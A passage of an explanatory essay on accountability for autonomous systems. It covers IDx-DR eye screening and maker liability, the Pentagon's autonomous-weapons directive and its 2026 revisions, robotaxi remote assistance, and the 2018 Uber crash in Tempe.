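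A change in the grading scale alone can change the result of a validation study. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another, with the same patients and software. A validator who reports a single figure without the grading criteria leaves out much of the finding.

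### When the maker accepts liability

Someone also has to answer for the patients whose disease an approved system misses. For IDx-DR, the maker volunteered to take on that liability. According to an article from the American Medical Association (AMA), Abràmoff argues that doctors who use the system hand over the diagnostic decision and should not be liable for how well the software makes it. The company took this position early on, and he says it is now AMA policy. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, defines an autonomous medical AI as one whose creator assumes medical liability. IDx also bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News.

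Accepting liability for the software's performance gives the company a financial reason to test well and to state the limits of use clearly. It also puts the cost on the party that knows most about the software. But this liability doesn't cover a practice's own mistakes, such as using the wrong camera, screening a patient who already has retinopathy, or never arranging the referral. Accepting liability is also not an admission of blame, since even a careful maker's software will miss some cases.

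Few companies have followed. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls the contractual arrangement "innovative but exceptional". Digital Diagnostics still sells the system under a new name, as its *LumineticsCore* page shows, and the review repeats the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics. The system is now one of three of its kind with FDA clearance, according to a 2026 article in Retinal Physician. According to a summary by Innolitics (2021), the FDA cleared a changed version in 2021 on the basis of a usability study and a reference to the original trial data.

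### Who judges the evidence

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without prior government approval. Waymo likewise uses its own approval guidelines to judge whether each software release is ready for the road. The practical case for self-certification is that the company's engineers know the system best and can test a new release without waiting months for an agency. The drawback is that the company also profits if the system passes, and usually sets the criteria.

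Independent assessment reduces that conflict, but how much depends on whether the assessor can choose the test and publish the results. An assessor may only check that the company followed its own procedure, or may owe the client confidentiality. Waymo's remote-assistance programme, for instance, has passed a third-party audit against industry best practice. Such an audit can show that the programme is well run, but it doesn't establish how often the cars crash.

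When assessors choose the test themselves, they can find large differences between products, as two studies of eye-screening algorithms show. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 retinal images from US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders. The researchers did not name the products, so clinics could not use the results to avoid the worst one. A later English study named all eight systems it tested, which already carried the CE mark needed for sale in the European Union. Their sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 84% to 99%, and they wrongly flagged between 4% and 61% of patients with no visible disease.

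A regulator can keep a product off the market, which an assessor usually cannot. It can also require targets to be set before anyone sees the results, as they were in the plan for the IDx-DR trial. But regulators tend to rely on evidence the company paid for, and they approve a stated use without controlling what happens in each clinic. (Armed forces have their own duties to test weapons, tied to the approval to use them.) The three arrangements work best together. For IDx-DR, the FDA made the decision, outside firms protected the trial's data, and IDx knew its software well enough to design a workable test.

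All of these bodies accept risk on behalf of other people. The FDA accepted software that misses about 13% of cases, presumably because many people with diabetes otherwise get no eye examination. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended examination schedule. A patient can decline the test, but a pedestrian cannot opt out of the risk from a robotaxi.

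Waymo defends early deployment by citing a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The reasoning is sound if the cars are slightly safer, but Kalra and Paddock showed that test-driving before release could not establish that they cause fewer deaths. Someone therefore has to decide whether to release the cars using less direct evidence, and the reasons for that decision should be on record.

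### What a safety case records

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Waymo's main claim is that its driverless cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company divides up the possible hazards, sets criteria for accepting each and checks the evidence against those criteria before release.

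Take the car from the design stage that brakes once it puts the probability of a person ahead above 5%. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a person 60 metres away in the dark | Night tests on a closed track | Sensor supplier |
| About 5 in 100 objects scored at 5% are people | Checks on labelled images that the network has not seen | Team that trained the network |
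| A collision is 19 times as bad as a needless stop | A value judgement, with written reasons | Executive who approved the threshold |
| The car drives only on roads like those in the tests | Map limits and weather controls | Operator |

If the car hits someone, investigators can find out which claim was false and who made it. The third row is the most unusual because it requires a named person to defend a value judgement that might otherwise appear only as a number in the code.

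The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for counterexamples. They can also address only the hazards they have thought of. A safety case for Waymo's cars could have missed the school-bus conflict this way. This is a good reason to give the draft to someone whose job is to find missing claims. Waymo says its safety case includes independent analysis of whether its process is appropriate, and that it later uses the crash data to check whether that process worked.

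A safety case also shows where one company's promise depends on another's. In the table, the supplier's night tests are useful only if the operator keeps the sensors clean. If nobody has accepted responsibility for cleaning them, the safety case should reveal that gap before an accident. Such a record makes it harder for anyone involved to say that the decision was someone else's, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, because a person may have made a false claim on good evidence.

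### When the test itself can do harm

In the IDx-DR trial, the software sent its answers to the firm managing the trial, and staff at the practices did not see them, so a wrong answer could not mislead a doctor. A car on a public road cannot be isolated from its surroundings in this way. Uber's test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in a test.

AI agents fall between these cases. Testers can give an agent imitation websites and accounts on a closed network, where its mistakes affect nobody. But if the network is connected to the internet, the agent can act on a real organisation's computers, and the people there may not know that a test is taking place.

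Whoever runs such a test therefore needs to assign responsibilities as well as set the pass mark. One person has to configure the test environment and vouch for its limits. Another has to watch the runs, with the authority to stop them. When a developer hires a contractor to do the testing, these jobs may belong to different companies. The developer might assume that the contractor has checked the network, while the contractor assumes that the developer is monitoring the agent. A contract can divide the costs between them, but the affected organisation never signed it. That organisation can't look for damage until someone tells it what happened, so the duty to notify it shouldn't wait until the two companies agree on who was at fault.

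## Deployment: who approves use, and on what conditions

A validator tests how a system behaves under particular conditions. The deployer, who may work for a different organisation, then has to decide whether to use it for a particular task, at a particular place and time. A clinic manager who buys IDx-DR, for example, has to judge whether the clinic's patients, camera and staff are similar enough to those in the trial. The manager can set conditions, such as referring everyone who gets no result. The manager can also decide not to use the software at all, and an approval means little without that power.

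Suppose a military test team runs target-recognition software 3,000 times over open desert, and it never picks a wrong target. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.1% in similar conditions. A commander then uses the software over a town, where it mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. The testers' claim about the desert is still true, but the commander assumed the software would also work over towns, which nobody had tested or claimed, and took on a risk that the testers never accepted. Others may share the responsibility, for instance if the testers described the limits vaguely, or if the designers could easily have made the software switch itself off outside the approved area.

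A deployer might turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. The Turkish company STM says a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's precision strikes. But a 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. If the analysts are right, whoever deployed it without a connection removed the operator STM describes.

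### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The main US rules on such decisions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced the 2012 directive and applies to the whole department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. It covers weapons from design to use, but not mines, unarmed vehicles or autonomous software for cyberattacks.

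The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", where engaging a target means using force against it. The definition covers weapons that an operator can watch and override (a person "on the loop") as well as those with nobody in or on the loop.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track them, determine when to fire and steer itself to the point of impact. Some homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch also count as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can recall them, because a person selected the target. The crew's tactics must make it likely that the missile will lock on only to what they chose.

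A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model does not. Just Security describes a case where this distinction could be hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks. If they do and the attack violates the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

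### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve, or even watch, each attack.

The directive also does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the UN said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates. There is a good case for flexibility, because a ship's crew may have no time to approve each shot at a volley of incoming missiles, whereas someone planning a strike on a building may have hours. But if a commander and a critic disagree about whether the level of judgment was appropriate, the directive gives them little basis for settling the disagreement.

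It also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the period and area that its commander and operators intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what they need to do, what the system will do and how to turn its functions on and off.

Under these rules, people can exercise much of their judgment before the weapon selects a target, by deciding where it will search, for how long and for what. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the directive came out, argues that such prior judgment can be enough. His critics dispute that it makes anyone morally responsible for the later strike. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

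A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The same article, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reported that the armed forces had revised their targeting doctrine in April. The new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The official may have described current practice accurately, but the directive would not prevent the department from changing that practice.

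### Three officials, twice

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. At each stage the officials have to verify a list of conditions, of which these are the most important:

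| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Equipment, training and doctrine have demonstrably made it possible |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions |
| Corrections | Not on the list | The weapon can be reprogrammed quickly if it behaves in unintended ways |
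| Monitoring | Not on the list | Arrangements exist to notice changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Fielding means placing a weapon in operational use or making it available for such use, however the department acquired it. A service therefore can't avoid the second approval by calling a weapon a prototype while using it in combat.

Any of the three can block a weapon by withholding approval, and each has a different reason to look for problems. The vice chairman represents the armed forces, while the under secretary for policy might worry more about allies or escalation. A working group that includes lawyers and testers helps them. But everyone in this process works for the federal government, and the department reviewing the weapon also wants to use it. The FDA, by contrast, had no plans to use IDx-DR. Secrecy is a practical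 reason to keep the review inside the department, since outsiders could seldom see the relevant evidence.

The officials also have to decide how many mistakes to tolerate. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. It gives no number, although the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The officials have to weigh one kind of error against another, as an engineer does when setting a car's threshold for braking. The directive's advantage is that it identifies who made that judgement.

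### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only equipment
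- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a drone's radio.

The two exemptions for defensive weapons make sense because an incoming missile leaves little time to respond, destroying it is usually less contentious than attacking a person, and a supervisor can intervene. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The department must also document why an exemption applies before development and again before fielding.

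However, the exemptions depend on how people intend to use a weapon, which can differ from what the weapon can do. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", which implies that it can carry out a whole mission while a person watches. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If such a limit exists only in orders and operating procedures, a commander could remove it without an engineer changing the drone.

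In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them, along with their list of conditions. Weapons must still be tested and checked for legality, but no group of senior officials has to verify that this has happened. The risk that these steps will be skipped seems real, because the Defense Science Board found in 2012 that wartime urgency had led the services to bypass formal testing. A waiver also concentrates responsibility, because one person accepts a risk that three would otherwise have examined.

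### What testers and commanders owe

The military services have to test their weapons. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets the standards, approves the test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the weapons under the office's oversight have met the standards. The tests must include adversaries who adapt. Unlike a diabetic patient screened by IDx-DR, an enemy may try to defeat the system by using decoys, jamming its signals or feeding it false data, and will probably change tactics once one stops working. Good results against last year's decoys may therefore be a poor guide to how a weapon will perform against new ones.

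Testing continues after the first round of operational trials. When engineers change the software, testers have to check that critical safety features still work. Any new operating state, meaning a condition or mode in which the system can run, needs its own tests. Some changes may require the services to test the whole weapon again.

A modified weapon needs both senior approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough from those of the approved version to put it outside the scope of the original review. This list is sensible because a new use can make a weapon more dangerous, just as new code can. But deciding whether a difference is substantial takes judgement, and the working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review only when the service or agency concerned asks.

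The commanders of US forces in each region or field of operations must use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval, and with the laws of war. They must also make sure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside the exempt categories, or modifies it to operate outside them, without specific approval.

A gun that shoots down drones over a base under an operator's supervision loses the exemption if a commander lets it fire at people approaching the fence or leaves it running unsupervised. The three officials never examined the gun for such use, and the testers may never have pointed it at a person. The commander is then responsible for deciding that it was fit for that use, much like the commander who used desert-tested software over a town.

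This is fair only if commanders know the limits. The directive therefore requires the services to train operators and to review regularly whether operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and can't do. If a manual didn't say that nobody had tested the gun in fog, a commander who used it in fog would have a reasonable defence, and attention should move to whoever wrote or approved the manual.

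### Pressure to say yes

The directive may not stay in its current form. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum also requires a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90 days ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision.

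The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week after Trump signed it, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left less room for human judgment. The memorandum makes commanders at every level personally accountable for certain obligations, but in Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary these concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance rather than mistaken attacks.

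Others want the revision to extend the rules. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the three officials might have to review the software that chooses a target as well as the drone that hits it.

A separate September 2026 memorandum on systems for stopping enemy drones shows how the department can change the incentives of those who approve weapons without changing the criteria. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's front office. Officials are to issue interim or conditional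 approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and they must use approvals and test results from other parts of the government. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

Commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, which is reasonable because a base without defences may lose people to a drone attack while officials deliberate. Reusing test results also saves time when the conditions are the same. But an official who doubts that another service's tests apply locally now has to defend that doubt in writing, while ExecutiveGov mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. Officials may therefore approve uses they would otherwise have questioned. The department says the memorandum does not change existing rules on operational use, according to *Department of War Accelerates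 Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a release published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created two days later to prepare a new military command for autonomous warfare, reflects the same preference for speed. Its tasks include prototyping a weapons-buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains.

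### The attempt to make it law

Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of the Pentagon's 2023 directive into law. The Pentagon could then no longer change those parts on its own. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would keep the existing review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and explain what the phrase requires.

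Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These requirements go beyond the directive, which allows a weapon to operate without supervision if it passes the senior review. Depending on their final wording, the new rules could make it hard to approve a weapon that loses contact with its operators after launch.

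The draft would set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help one service learn from another's mistakes. It would also ban the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Another weakness is that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, which would check whether the weapons work as expected.

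The draft had not become law by mid-November 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 in July, and the Senate had not taken up the bill since. The House of Representatives passed its own version in July. On autonomy, the House committee's text would require the Pentagon to update its directive but leave it more discretion than the Senate draft. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work restarts under a Democratic majority. Jack Reed, who introduced much of the Senate language with Chris Coons, would then be in line to chair the Senate committee.

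### Ten projects in practice

A written procedure works only if the people building the systems follow it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare look at whether they do. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* says the GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance data or help people make tactical decisions.

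Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said the requirements for their projects did not align with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although the principles encourage this.

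The survey doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The GAO compared the projects with the memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that the memo should be followed but had not made it an instruction. Some of the ten projects aren't weapons, and some are at an early stage. Ten projects are also too few to show how common these problems are among the 300.

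Even so, the three answers about monitoring are worrying. If one of those projects became an autonomous weapon that needed senior review, officials could not properly approve it for fielding without arrangements for monitoring. A tool that only recommends targets to a person might never reach those officials. A team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system may not build in the records needed for monitoring, which are harder to add later. If the system then started making more mistakes in a new region, it might cause serious harm before anyone noticed.

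In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI division to hire ten staff, but only three of the posts were filled by February 2026, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the department deal with the understaffing and define more clearly the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI. The department agreed but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

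### A strike on a petrol station

Combatants are already using weapons that raise these questions. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation reported by Outlook India, people directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific target there.

In the wreckage, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software. They also found software that appeared to choose the target by sight, and they believe the target was the station's propane tanks. These conclusions come from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target.

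It is less clear whether this makes the drone an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. If the operators had selected the station as the target and the software only chose which part of it to hit, the drone would resemble a semi-autonomous weapon that guides itself over the last stretch. If they had only sent it to the area to attack whatever matched a stored description, it would be autonomous. The wreckage can show what the software could do, but the operators' orders would be better evidence of which decisions they had left to it.

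On either account, people sent an armed drone towards a petrol station, where they could expect to find civilians. People had also installed its recognition software and decided to rely on it in a city. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take feasible precautions, and the people planning a strike can do both before launch. The fact that the software selected the propane tanks does not excuse anyone from those duties.

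The case would be harder if the operators had aimed at a military depot and the software had selected a petrol station several streets away. Blame would then depend on who had tested the software in cities, what error rate they found and whether the operators knew it. The operators would bear much of the blame if they had ignored a warning, but it would lie mainly with the people who approved the drone if they had hidden its error rate.

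### No new duties from Geneva

International rules could require every country to settle such questions before using a weapon. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, met in Geneva for a review conference. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

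UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

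NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that the agreement creates no new restrictions. It therefore gives designers, testers and commanders no new duties at any stage of a weapon's life. Existing humanitarian law still applies, and each government continues to decide who must approve a weapon and on what evidence.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The committee wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the development and use of the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would put much of the burden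 on validators, who would have to show before deployment that they could predict what a weapon would do. Any of the convention's 128 parties could still block such a rule in 2028, because they decide by consensus.

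## Operation: the people who still watch and assist

People continue to work on an autonomous system after it is approved for use. A robotaxi company with no staff in its cars still employs people to answer requests from the cars, monitor the fleet, respond to collisions and take vehicles off the road if necessary. How much blame these people deserve for a crash depends on what they could see and change.

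### Driving from a distance and answering a question

In remote driving, a person in an office steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the onboard software continues to drive. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written for the driverless-truck company Aurora, compares remote assistance to a dispatcher advising a human trucker, for instance about an unusual road closure.

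A Waymo car might ask a human agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect, and can delay or reject it. In a video Waymo published, a car waits before following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

A slow connection is much more dangerous for remote driving than for remote assistance. At 40 mph, a car covers about 18 feet in 300 milliseconds, a delay that research suggests can already make remote driving unsafe. If the car's software does the braking, a remote agent's answer can arrive seconds late without causing a collision.

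Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars' software instead of watching the cars, so they are not "on the loop" in the usual sense. An agent answers a request within seconds, then moves on to one from another car. This spares people from staring at screens on which little happens, but agents can correct only the errors that the software flags as uncertain. If the software classifies a person as a harmless object with high confidence, it sends no request.

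Some companies allow people to do more. Tesla's operators can drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, for example to move a car stuck in a bad position. At May Mobility, agents approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, so a person is in the loop only for those manoeuvres.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

These details come mostly from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His staff published their findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The answers from five of the companies show how much practice varies:

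| Company | Where the remote staff work | Can they move the vehicle? | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Only by prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
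| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |

Waymo built its 2 mph tool to get a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder. By February 2026, its staff had used the tool only in training.

Markey's staff objected to Waymo's use of agents abroad partly because of the longer delay, which is one of their weaker arguments. The 300-millisecond threshold they cite comes from research on remote driving, and they acknowledge that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" in total, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference. Whether the scene changes during those seconds, and whether the software detects the change, matters more.

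They also objected that the agents in the Philippines, about half of those on duty, need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and tests them separately on each type of request. A good test on school buses would be better evidence that an agent can answer a question about a US school bus than a general licence from either country. But Waymo has not published the agents' test results, and a licence at least shows that somebody outside the company has examined them.

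The working conditions differ too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours in the seat. Waymo gives random drug and alcohol tests to 45% of its agents every three months and retrains all of them every six months.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo treated this as a trade secret, along with its incident-level records, its operating manuals and its rules on how many vehicles each agent may serve. When asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part, Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice. May Mobility argued that companies measure remote assistance sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead.

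The missing request rate matters because the number of staff alone doesn't show whether there are enough of them. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. Suppose that each request takes an agent 30 seconds. If every car sends one request an hour, 25 agents working without a pause could handle them all, so 70 would be plenty. If an emergency raises the rate to six an hour, Waymo would need at least 150. San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 caused a surge of this kind.

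Waymo argues that the number of requests is irrelevant because the software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests and how often an agent's answer changed what the car did. Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque" in a letter to NHTSA urging federal oversight.

### When the answer is wrong

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But according to his staff's summary of an investigation by the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

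The software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect something in the way. A wrong answer to a factual question is harder to reject, because the software requests an answer when its own evidence is unclear. The human agent who answers doesn't steer, but the answer helps determine what the car does. Distinguishing driving from advising therefore establishes who had physical control of the car, but not who contributed to the mistake.

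Waymo immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and requires them to retrain before they return to live work. This is a reasonable precaution, but an investigator should also ask how clear the image was, how Waymo had worded the question and why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus, because people other than the agent decided those things.

### Collisions and the power to stop

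Waymo's most experienced agents belong to its Event Response Team, which is based only in the United States (Waymo, 2026). After a collision, they talk to the police and the passenger, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. The car is supposed to alert an operator within about a tenth of a second. Waymo has designed it to pull over after a collision whether or not anyone confirms what happened.

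Staff can also take vehicles out of service before anything goes wrong. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and will withdraw some robotaxis if they can't keep up. This makes someone responsible for noticing the overload and accepting the lost fares, which is more useful than a general promise of human oversight. If a company doesn't stop its service in time, a regulator may have to stop it.

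### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg hit her on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
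|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second, with no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
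| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not recognize that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed the software to anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its safety drivers to deal with jaywalkers.

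Uber was worried about false alarms, so it programmed the car to delay braking for one second. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, the car would slow gently, even though harder braking would make the impact less severe. Uber relied on the safety driver to make up for this, but the system didn't warn her until a fifth of a second before impact.

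The car was a Volvo with its own emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its brake switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the brake would have worked. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together.

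About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, after installing a tablet that made it easier to record events. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the video. Its self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations managed safety without experience in that field.

Vasquez could still have acted. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and avoid the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

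When the NTSB names a "probable cause", it does not assign blame or liability. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. He called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first (Insurance Journal, 2019).

In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. The only person prosecutors charged was Vasquez, who was accused of negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona law journal article. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

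### Why people watch reliable machines badly

Uber's plan depended on a person paying close attention to a machine that usually needed no help. Researchers have studied this kind of task in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB summarises their results as showing that people are very poor at it. They check less as they come to trust the system, a tendency known as automation complacency. They also detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor worse at detecting the failures that remain.

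Suppose that a test car needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles and that the driver covers 100 miles per shift. On average, 100 shifts pass between emergencies, and then the driver has a few seconds to respond. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, the average gap grows to 1,000 shifts. The car is safer, but the driver has even less reason to expect trouble. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

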